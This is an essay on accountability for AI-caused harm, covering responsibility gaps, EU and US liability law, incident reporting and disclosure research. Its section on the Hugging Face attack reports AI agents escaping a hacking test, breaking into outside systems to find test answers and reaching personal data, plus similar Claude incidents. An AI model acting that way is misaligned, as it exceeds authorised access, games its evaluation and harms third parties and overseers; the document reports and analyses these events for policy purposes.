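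The comparison works best where the evidence consists of records. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it announced, reported its incidents on time and trained a model on the data it declared. Environmental figures also come from records, such as electricity bills, water meter readings and chip-hours, which are much like a company's accounts. An auditor with access to them could verify a data centre's declared consumption far more confidently than anyone can certify that a chatbot is safe.

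## Who answers when an AI system causes harm?

An auditor can find a fault, but someone else has to decide who must answer for the harm it caused. That is difficult when several organisations helped build and run the system, none of them intended the harm, and the software did something its makers had not predicted.

### Many hands

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for computer systems. The most important for AI is the problem of many hands, a phrase the political theorist Dennis Thompson had earlier applied to government. When many people contribute to an outcome, each can truthfully say that their part was small. Nissenbaum's main example was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, killing at least three of them. Its software contained errors, its designers had removed the hardware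 safety locks that protected patients on earlier models, and the manufacturer was slow to believe hospitals that reported problems.

The other barriers are more like excuses. Programmers regard bugs as inevitable, so nobody feels at fault for any particular one. Staff blame the computer. Software companies claim ownership of their products but disclaim responsibility for them in the licence. Thirty years later, Nguyen and colleagues list similar barriers for AI and add that organisations have incentives to resist transparency.

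### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning systems create a "responsibility gap", meaning harms for which nobody can fairly be blamed. We normally hold someone responsible only if they knew enough to foresee what would happen and had some control over it. The maker of an ordinary machine specifies how it behaves, and an operator who ignores the manual is at fault. But if a machine changes its own rules as it learns, neither the maker nor the operator can predict its behaviour. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept the gap.

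Critics reply that responsibility doesn't require predicting the exact act. A dog's owner can't predict whom it will bite, but she knows that dogs bite and decides whether to use a lead. A developer likewise knows that its model will sometimes fail, and decides how much to test it and when to release it. Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that a responsibility gap appears only if people choose to leave responsibility unassigned. Daniel Tigard went further in 2021 and denied that the technology creates a gap at all.

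These replies seem right about companies, which choose to sell or use a system and profit from it. They are less convincing about individuals. An engineer who tuned one part of a model may have had no reason to expect the harm and no power to prevent it. In 2021, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished several responsibility gaps, including one in culpability and one in the duty to prevent harm. Strict liability, which makes a company pay whether or not it was careless, compensates the victim without finding anyone culpable. John Danaher warned in 2016 that when nobody is culpable, people who want someone to punish may settle on a scapegoat.

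One way to fill the gap is to assign duties before anything goes wrong. Since 2016, British banks have had to name a senior manager for each main area of their business, and regulators can penalise a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach there. For a lending model, the regulator asks what the manager did about testing, complaints and data accuracy, so nobody has to predict a particular output. This fails if the bank names someone who can't delay a launch or reject a vendor.

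### Blame and the nearest operator

In a 2019 study of accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France flight 447, Madeleine Clare Elish found that blame repeatedly fell on human operators who had only limited control over what the automated system did. She called such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its maker rather than the person using it.

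In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators faulted her but also found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during self-driving and cut the staff in each car from two to one. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

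Juries can divide the blame between a system's user and its maker. In August 2025, a Miami jury found a driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash that killed Naibel Benavides Leon. The car's Autopilot system was on, and the driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. Tesla argued that the driver alone was at fault, but the jury ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it as punishment. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. The family's lawyers used crash data that Tesla had said it could not find, but that their own expert recovered from the car. Without that data, blaming only the driver would have been much easier.

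A loan officer who approves a model's refusals is in a similar position. The EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. If the bank allows the officer only two minutes per file, he has little time to check the model's decisions, and his signature mainly lets the bank blame him for mistakes.

### Four companies and one wrong credit file

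In the simplest version of the loan story, the vendor also developed the model. Supply chains are often longer. Suppose one company trained the model and the vendor built it into the software the bank uses. A credit agency supplied the debt records after matching the applicant by name to the wrong woman.

| Company | Evidence it holds | What it could have done | Can she sue it in the EU? |
|---|---|---|---|
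| Credit agency | Both women's files and the matching rule | Match on date of birth as well as name | Yes, under the GDPR |
| Developer | Training data and test results | Warn buyers how much one wrong debt changes a score | Rarely; it may never have held her data |
| Vendor | Software logs and settings | Flag files that conflict with the application form | Only if it broke its own data-protection duties |
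| Bank | Her application, the score and the letter | Ask her to confirm the debts before refusing | Yes, under the GDPR and national law |

The agency and the bank could have prevented the error most easily. The developer knows most about the model, but the model worked as designed. The applicant knows only the bank, so she will probably start there. Article 82 of the GDPR makes each company that bears any responsibility for the damage liable for all of it, so she doesn't have to work out who did what. Once the bank has paid her, it can recover the agency's share. She must still prove a loss, such as the extra interest she paid to another lender.

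The way courts divide a loss also affects whether anyone prevents the next one. American judges sometimes use a formula from a 1947 case about a barge, under which a company is careless if it skips a precaution for which

B < P × L.

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose that checking dates of birth costs €0.20 per application, and that mix-ups otherwise affect one applicant in 2,000 and cost each of them €1,000. The expected loss is €0.50 per application, so the check is worth making. But if the law split every loss equally among the four companies, each would expect to pay €0.125 per application, which is less than the check costs, so none would have a financial reason to make it. If the law instead put the whole loss on the company that could have checked, that company would save money by checking.

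US courts have dealt with a similar mistake. TransUnion, a credit agency, compared customers' first and last names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez after his name came up. A jury awarded more than $60 million to 8,185 people. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that only the 1,853 whose misleading reports had gone to other businesses could sue for the false alerts. The rest had the same error in their files, but the court held that it had not yet harmed them.

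Even more parties contribute to environmental harm. If a data centre drains a town's water supply, the neighbours can't work out how much of the loss comes from the bank's lending model, and they shouldn't have to. The site's operator is the sensible party to sue or charge because it holds the permits and the meters, can change the cooling, and can pass the cost on to its customers. Carbon emissions are harder to litigate. In 2025 a German court accepted in principle that a large emitter could owe a share of the damage from climate change, but it rejected a Peruvian farmer's claim against the energy company RWE. A training run that emits 6,350 tonnes of carbon dioxide produces roughly one six-millionth of a year's global emissions. Its proportional share of €1 million in damage would be about 17 cents, so a carbon price is a more practical remedy than a lawsuit.

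### The EU's new product liability rules

Since the 1980s, EU countries have made manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without requiring the victim to prove carelessness. It was often unclear whether software counted as a product. The revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, expressly includes software and AI systems. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

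Suppose a diabetic patient follows a dose recommended by an AI app and ends up in hospital. She must prove that the app was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but the evidence is on the company's servers. If she shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the app was defective. It must also presume a defect if she shows an obvious malfunction in normal use, or a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury.

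If the technology is so complex that proof would still be excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. If a foundation model inside the app was the defective component, she may also be able to sue its developer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she may be able to sue an importer too.

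The directive also deals with much of Matthias's problem. According to its preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Many countries make an exception for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers may rely on this exception, though they will find it difficult to argue that nobody could have known that language models make things up.

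The directive doesn't help the refused loan applicant. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files. Its preamble excludes purely financial loss, privacy violations and discrimination on their own, the harms that automated decisions most often cause. Companies can't claim under it either.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to cover some of these cases. It would have applied to fault-based claims, including those for discrimination. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and presumed that a proven fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October. Opponents thought the directive unnecessary alongside the AI Act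 and the new product rules, but that argument is weak for hiring and lending, where a claimant must now rely on the GDPR, discrimination law and 27 national laws on fault.

### Chatbots and vendors in North American courts

Air Canada tried to avoid liability for wrong information its chatbot gave a customer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket immediately and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline refused to pay because its policy did not allow refunds after travel. It suggested to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected this as "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It awarded Moffatt about C$812,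 including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault, because only the airline could have corrected the chatbot.

Suing a vendor is harder than suing the company a customer dealt with. Derek Mobley, who says more than a hundred employers rejected him, sued Workday, which supplied their screening software. Workday argued that it was not the employer. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that employers had made Workday their agent by handing over the task of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 the judge allowed other applicants over 40 to join. If the theory succeeds at trial, developers of lending and tenant-screening tools could face similar claims.

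In another case, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that a mother could bring product-liability claims over a Character.AI chatbot that she blamed for her son's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no final judgment. Florida has since sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for allegedly concealing ChatGPT's risks (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Suing the chief executive personally is one answer to the problem of many hands, but Florida will have to show what Altman himself knew and did. By mid-November, at least eight states had sued OpenAI over harm from its chatbot (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

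### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face, though no person had told them to. Hugging Face made the first public report in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, which describes how the agents reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had reconstructed events from more than 17,000 recorded actions and informed the police, but it did not yet know whose model was behind the intrusion, so it could not hold anyone to account.

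OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, had attacked Hugging Face to find the solutions to an internal test of hacking ability. A week later, OpenAI said it had deactivated the prototype and that the models had also used four accounts on other services. It asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. A fuller account followed in late August, according to Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*.

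Accounts conflict over who first noticed the attack. In its July statement, OpenAI credits its own security team with discovering the activity. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says that by OpenAI's own account the company learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). Both accounts might be partly true if OpenAI's staff saw something odd on their own network without realising where it led. The difference matters because a developer can't promise to stop future attacks if it depends on its victims to notice them.

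OpenAI disclosed other figures only under legal pressure. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The company has warned dozens of organisations that agents entered their systems, and in some cases the agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses. Bonta had issued a subpoena in September, and complains that OpenAI replied mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

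### Lawsuits over the attack

Two lawsuits now test whether a company can escape responsibility because its AI acted alone. On 29 September, a legal nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime law. The group argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). It relies on a state law, in force since January, that bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

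The law rules out Air Canada's argument, but a defendant can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. OpenAI would have some difficulty arguing this, because it was testing the models' ability to hack and had deliberately made them less likely to refuse. It may not have expected an attack on Hugging Face in particular, but an escape was an obvious risk of such a test.

Bonta sued on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that it misled people about its safety practices. He wants a court to order changes, take away profits from the alleged misconduct and impose fines of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the fines would total only $200,000, so the court order and the loss of profits matter far more. According to Boone, OpenAI replied that Bonta was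 singling it out for a problem that every major lab has identified, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards.

Hugging Face had publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. A victim that works with the company that harmed it may prefer cooperating to suing, which leaves prosecutors and campaigners to defend the public interest.

### What the European Commission has asked

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to officials quoted by Euronext. In Anthropic's incident, which was similar to OpenAI's, Claude models entered the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission first used its new power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models in August, when it demanded information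 about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. More than 30 companies received such requests, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that in September a spokesman reminded developers that the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission then sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific requests after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. Uuk notes that it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

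In early December, the European Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open that month or in January and could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. For a company with sales of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million.

The main legal doubt is whether the AI Act's exemption for research activities covers the two incidents, since both happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act applies to models that escape from a testing environment. The Commission may argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. That argument looks stronger for a model already on sale in the EU than for a prototype that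 OpenAI never meant to release. But exempting a test makes little sense once it has reached someone else's computers, and if the courts rule that the exemption still applies, lawmakers should end it for such cases.

### Duties to report incidents

EU reporting duties appear wider than those in California's SB 53, which state officials said did not cover the Hugging Face attack. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Herbosch (2026) argues that this attack was reportable under the AI Act but that future ones may not be. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". It defines serious incidents by their results, which include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

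A break-in that the victim stops early may cause none of those results. The voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, is more specific and calls for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. But OpenAI filed no formal report about an earlier incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

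Data-protection law leaves another gap. Under the GDPR, an organisation must usually tell its regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach of personal data it holds, but it may not know that an agent got in. The developer's logs might record the break-in, so developers should have a duty to warn the organisations their agents enter. Alan Chan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that agents carry identifiers, which would let a victim trace an agent to whoever runs it.

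Aviation offers a model for reporting near misses. Since 1976 NASA has collected more than two million confidential reports from pilots and controllers. The US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days. AI companies might be equally candid if prompt reporting earned them some leniency. But a company, unlike a pilot reporting a personal mistake, could use leniency to excuse a decision to save money on containment. A reasonable compromise would reduce penalties for companies that report promptly and leave victims free to sue.

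### Protection for staff who speak up

Employees often know about a danger before any regulator does, and companies can penalise them for speaking about it. In May 2024, journalists reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the condition. A month later, current and former employees of leading AI developers published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

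SB 53 partly addresses this by protecting staff who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety arising from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. It also requires large developers to give these staff an anonymous internal channel for reports. But it protects only employees whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety risks. A contractor, or an engineer on another team who discovers a hidden incident, may have to rely on older laws.

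EU whistleblower protection covers more people, including contractors and former staff. Since August 2026 it has applied to anyone who reports a breach of the AI Act, and the AI Office has run an encrypted reporting channel since November 2025. But a worker must have reasonable grounds to believe a breach occurred, which is hard to judge when lawyers dispute whether the Act covers a particular test. Most employees of the leading developers work in the United States, where EU employment protections help them little.

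Penalties for retaliation need to reach the people who order it. Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, tried to identify the author of an anonymous letter that raised concerns about a colleague. British regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018, in their first case under the senior managers rules, and he kept his job.

Protecting employees from dismissal also does not ensure that anyone acts on their warnings. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, the Dutch tax office lawyer who objected to the treatment of parents, wrote a memo advising the office to compensate them. Her superiors set the advice aside, and parliament did not see the memo until October 2020. An outside body with a duty to investigate and reply might have acted on it years earlier.

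## Does disclosure change what companies and users do?

Governments made banks, food companies and chemical plants disclose information long before they asked the same of AI developers. Research on those older laws shows that disclosure changes conduct mainly when readers have a real choice, or when a regulator or campaign group can use the information on their behalf. The evidence on AI is thinner, and includes one well-known audit of commercial products, a few sets of experiments and some public-sector cases.

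### Eight disclosure laws in the United States

Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, reviewed research on eight American disclosure systems to see whether each had achieved its purpose. A disclosure law can change behaviour without achieving its purpose. For example, a nutrition labelling law meant to prevent heart disease fails if shoppers use the labels to choose biscuits with fewer calories but more saturated fat.

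| What organisations had to disclose | Verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | Highly effective | Investors use them routinely, and managers respond to investors |
| Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles | Highly effective | Restaurants with top grades earned more, and hygiene scores rose |
| Mortgage lending by race, sex, income and area | Highly effective | Community groups and regulators put pressure on banks |
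| Nutrients in packaged food | Moderately effective | Some shoppers changed their habits; companies mostly added healthier versions of existing products |
| Toxic chemicals released by factories | Moderately effective | Reported releases halved between 1988 and 1999, partly through changes in reporting |
| Hazardous chemicals at work | Moderately effective | Some employers switched to safer chemicals, but many workers could not follow the data sheets |
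| Medical errors in hospitals | Ineffective | Few patients used the report cards |
| Planned factory closures | Ineffective | Workers got 60 days' notice but no new options |

Fung and colleagues found that disclosure worked when the information fitted into decisions people were already making. It had to matter to them, reach them when and where they were choosing, and be easy to understand. The disclosing organisation then had to notice their reaction and have a reason to respond.

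The mortgage law is the closest parallel to lending by AI. A refused borrower could do little with her bank's lending statistics, but community groups used them to build public cases against particular banks. Regulators also considered lending records when a bank sought to merge with another, so a bad record could prevent the merger. Without strong rules against discrimination, the groups might not have been able to change anything with the figures.

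*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examined eighteen disclosure policies and concluded that such policies are often ineffective or counterproductive. Disclosure systems can also decay. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2002) explains that the costs fall on a few organisations with good reason to resist, while the benefits are spread among many users who rarely organise. American financial disclosure, however, improved over seventy years because investors pressed for it and each major scandal gave reformers a chance to strengthen it.

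### A success story that failed a retest

For years, the restaurant grades were the standard example of disclosure that works. In a 2003 study, Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie credited them with cutting hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%, and nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted grading.

*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) checked the original study's result using hospital data from 1983 to 2009, rather than the original five years. Southern California had suffered the state's largest salmonella outbreak before Los Angeles introduced grades in 1998, and admissions were already falling from a peak in 1994. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to nearby counties that had not changed their grading policies, they found the same "effect". With a better comparison, the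 effect in Los Angeles disappeared.

They did not re-examine the findings that hygiene scores rose and customers moved to cleaner restaurants, so the grades may still have changed how restaurants and customers behaved. But any claim that a disclosure rule has made AI safer should be tested in a similar way, by comparing companies the rule covers with companies it doesn't.

### Which conditions does AI meet?

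A person choosing between two chatbots is like someone choosing a restaurant. She can switch in a minute, and a grade beside each model's name would reach her as she was deciding. Business customers are in an even stronger position, because they can demand test results before signing a contract and a developer will notice if they leave. A loan applicant, a benefit claimant or a neighbour of a data centre is more like a worker at a closing factory, who may receive accurate information but have no alternative.

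Most AI disclosure is also much harder to use than a letter grade in a window. Few customers will read a system card of more than a hundred pages. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) advises governments to look for other tools when nobody agrees on how to measure a risk, when the risk is hard to explain, or when officials lack the capacity to oversee disclosure. All three problems arise with tests for dangerous abilities. Energy use is easier to measure, although companies still measure it in different ways. Scores in the Foundation Model Transparency Index have fallen, roughly as one would expect when few users organise to demand more transparency.

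Disclosure can work even if hardly anyone reads it, because companies may act in anticipation. American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the public saw the first figures.

### The audit that named three companies

The best evidence that publicity can change an AI product comes from face analysis. Gender Shades, a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial programs that classify a face as male or female. The photographs showed 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries, chosen to include many women and people with darker skin. The programs made very few mistakes on lighter-skinned men but misclassified 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women. The researchers sent the results privately to Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++, in December 2017, and the companies' names became public two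 months later.

For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies.

| Company | In the first audit? | Error on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

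All three named companies released new versions within 190 days of the private warning. The new versions were more accurate for darker-skinned women, and their overall error rates also fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points.

This study shows that the named companies were ahead by August 2018, but it can't establish that they improved faster than the others, because nobody had tested Kairos and Amazon in 2017. There is better evidence that the audit caused at least some of the change, since Microsoft and IBM both referred to it when they announced their updates.

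Several conditions favoured the audit. The measure was simple, the customers were software developers who could switch supplier, and each company could see its rivals' results. The researchers could also repeat the test without anyone's permission. This mattered because IBM reported an error rate of only 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%, while the auditors counted every answer.

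The improvement may not extend far beyond the task the auditors measured. In 2019, a US government laboratory tested 189 algorithms, including many that check whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. IBM caused a different harm when it tried to diversify its data by building a collection of faces from Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them.

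Making face recognition more accurate also doesn't settle whether the police should use it. In June 2020, during mass protests against racism in policing, IBM left the face-recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would stop selling the technology to the police, at least temporarily. The audit had given campaigners evidence, but the companies took these steps only under much wider political pressure.

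### Two Dutch systems for detecting welfare fraud

A court ruled against SyRI, the Dutch fraud-detection system, in 2020, partly because of the secrecy around it. The system marked the people with the highest scores as worth investigating. According to Leiden University's *Risk profiling act SyRI off the table* (2020), an agency could then search its files, visit the person's home or hold a hearing to prepare sanctions.

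In court, the government refused to disclose meaningful information about how SyRI drew its conclusions. Human Rights Watch (2020) reports that the court was not persuaded the secrecy was necessary, and points out that people under suspicion could hardly challenge a risk calculation they could not see. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* explains that the judges accepted that detecting fraud was a pressing social need, but found that the law did not fairly balance that need against people's privacy. An analysis from the University of Antwerp highlights the court's demand for "transparency in the interest of verifiability".

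The ruling forced the state to stop using SyRI, which probably changed its conduct more than a published description of the system would have. The court did not need to see the risk model, because it could treat the lack of information as a reason to rule against the state. The state therefore lost the usual advantage of staying silent. But Parliament later passed a broader law on sharing data between agencies, nicknamed "Super SyRI" by critics, which took effect in 2025.

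Amsterdam took the opposite approach with Smart Check, a model meant to select welfare applications for closer investigation. The city documented the model, sought outside advice, consulted a council that represents welfare recipients and tested for bias. It chose an interpretable model with 15 inputs, excluding nationality and sex. The early version still wrongly flagged too many people without Dutch nationality, so the developers reweighted the training data, and the measured bias fell.

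In 2023 Amsterdam ran a pilot on about 1,600 real applications. The model was biased again, but in a different way: it now wrongly flagged more women and Dutch nationals. It also did no better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate. The city abandoned it that November, and later gave journalists enough access to reconstruct what had gone wrong.

Smart Check failed to produce a fair and useful fraud model, but it worked fairly well as a test of accountability. Officials set out what would count as success, saw that the model fell short and stopped. The welfare recipients' council had opposed the project from early on, and listening to it sooner might have saved several years' work. The case could also discourage other cities from being open, because Amsterdam's openness drew international attention to its failed model, while a city that tests less and publishes nothing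 may avoid criticism for a worse one.

### An energy label for chatbots

Household appliances in Europe carry energy labels, and several researchers want the same for AI models. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) tested the idea on 365 people in the United Kingdom. Participants chose between two fictional models, one with five stars for performance and the other with three. A control group of 192 saw only the stars. The other 173 also saw an energy grade, which was F for the five-star model and B for the three-star one.

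Klesel and Messer report that 39.3% of people who saw energy grades chose the weaker but more efficient model, compared with 4.7% of the control group. The share choosing it rose about eightfold, while the odds, meaning the number of people who chose it divided by the number who did not, rose almost 13-fold. The paper's chi-squared value, which measures how far two groups differ from what chance would produce, is 269.63. This doesn't match the reported shares, which imply about 66, but either value is far too large for chance to plausibly explain the difference.

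Both options ran on the same model, GPT-4o mini, but participants did not know this. Those who picked the "efficient" option were less satisfied, with a median rating of 5.33 compared with 6.00, and thought its answers were worse. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, meaning that people who expected weaker answers perceived them as weaker. That is plausible, but participants chose their own option, so those who cared about energy may have been stricter judges. Assigning the options at random would settle the question.

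The experimental setting probably explains much of the size of the effect on choice. Participants spent about ten minutes on one task with nothing at stake, and a student with an essay due or a lawyer checking a contract might care more about the stars. Effects outside the laboratory are often much smaller. Klesel and Messer cite research in which households typically cut their energy use by about 2% after being shown how it compared with their neighbours'.

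One proposal is to make the efficient model the default. Another is to send each question automatically to the smallest model that can answer it well. Either would save energy even if most users ignored energy labels, and developers could introduce both now.

### When disclosure lowers trust

Disclosing AI use can also reduce trust. In thirteen experiments published in 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people and organisations who disclosed using AI for a task were trusted less than those who did not. In one, students' trust in a teacher fell by about 16% when they learned that the teacher had used AI for grading. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, though it fell less among people who liked technology. People whose AI use was exposed by someone else were trusted even less than those who disclosed it themselves.

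If disclosing AI use lowers trust, a person who expects not to be caught has a reason to stay silent, especially if rivals also stay silent. A legal duty to disclose can remove some of the advantage of silence, but only if someone enforces it. Lower trust isn't necessarily bad. Students may reasonably want to know who graded their essays, and their trust should fall if the grading was careless.

Labels become harmful when they lower trust in accurate and inaccurate material alike. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi reported in 2024 that nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain were less likely to believe headlines labelled as AI-generated, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. Labelling a headline "false" had about three times the effect. Many readers apparently treat an "AI" label as a warning about whether the headline is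 true, although it only describes how the headline was made.

### Seeing without governing

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in 2018 that people who want accountable algorithms rely too much on seeing inside them. People who inspect a system may not understand it, and even if they do, that doesn't give them the power to change it. An organisation can hide something important in a mass of published material. If people repeatedly see wrongdoing and nothing follows, they may become cynical instead of demanding reform. Openness can also expose vulnerable people to harm, and it puts the burden on individuals to find and interpret the information.

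Ananny and Crawford also point out that an algorithm is only one part of a system of people, rules and machines. Someone who reads the code of a credit model will not learn why the bank chose its cut-off, how much time staff spend on appeals or what the vendor's contract says. Ananny and Crawford therefore recommend examining the whole system, not only the model. Their criticism applies strongly to laws that don't require companies to act on what they publish, such as New York City's hiring law, under which an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

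Disclosure can make conduct worse if it makes people feel less responsible. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. Those who had to disclose this conflict of interest exaggerated more than those who did not, and the people they advised failed to discount the advice enough. An AI company might similarly publish a known fault and then treat any resulting harm as the customer's problem.

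Supporters of disclosure reply that governments need information before they can write stronger rules, and the toxic-release law supports this claim. Home buyers largely ignored the figures, but federal officials who had wanted stricter controls for over a decade finally had reliable data, and stricter laws and regulations followed. Mortgage data likewise showed many people that discrimination was common, which helped justify tougher enforcement. In these cases disclosure contributed to reform instead of replacing it, but it took officials who were already looking for evidence to turn the data into rules.

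But courts and governments don't always need this information before they act. The Dutch court stopped SyRI without learning how its model worked, and a government can tax a power station's emissions without knowing which chatbots use its electricity. A company that says regulators must wait for better data may itself be withholding that data. A sensible law would set a deadline for companies to provide the data and a default rule that applies if they miss it.

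### Bans, standards, prices and siting limits

Disclosure leaves the decision to the people who receive the information. This is useful when their preferences legitimately differ, as when a writer wants the strongest model and a shop wants the cheapest adequate one. It is a poor remedy for practices nobody should have to accept. Weil and colleagues give the example of mercury in food, where a ban is more suitable because a label would leave some people exposed. The EU's AI Act bans a few practices outright, including building face-recognition databases from images collected indiscriminately from the internet. Telling people that their photographs are in such a database would help them very little.

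A performance standard sets a minimum and lets companies decide how to meet it. For example, a regulator could bar lenders from using a model whose error rate for any large group exceeds a stated limit, so applicants would not have to read the test results or find another bank. But someone has to choose the measure, and the COMPAS dispute showed that reasonable measures can conflict. As with a disclosure rule, a company may also improve the measured result and neglect everything else.

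Germany's 2023 energy-efficiency law directly limits the energy that data centres lose to cooling and other overheads. Sites that open from July 2026 must reach an overhead factor of 1.2 or less, but they have time after opening to do so. The cap does not limit how many chips a site contains, and an operator might meet it by using more water.

A chatbot that answers a billion prompts a day, using 0.3 watt-hours for each, on a grid that emits 0.35 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, would cost its operator about €3.1 million a year at a carbon price of €80 a tonne. That is less than a thousandth of a cent per prompt, so it would hardly change how often people use the chatbot. The carbon price would have more effect by making coal power less profitable than cleaner electricity. It would not help a town whose river is running low, because a tonne of carbon costs the same wherever a company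 emits it.

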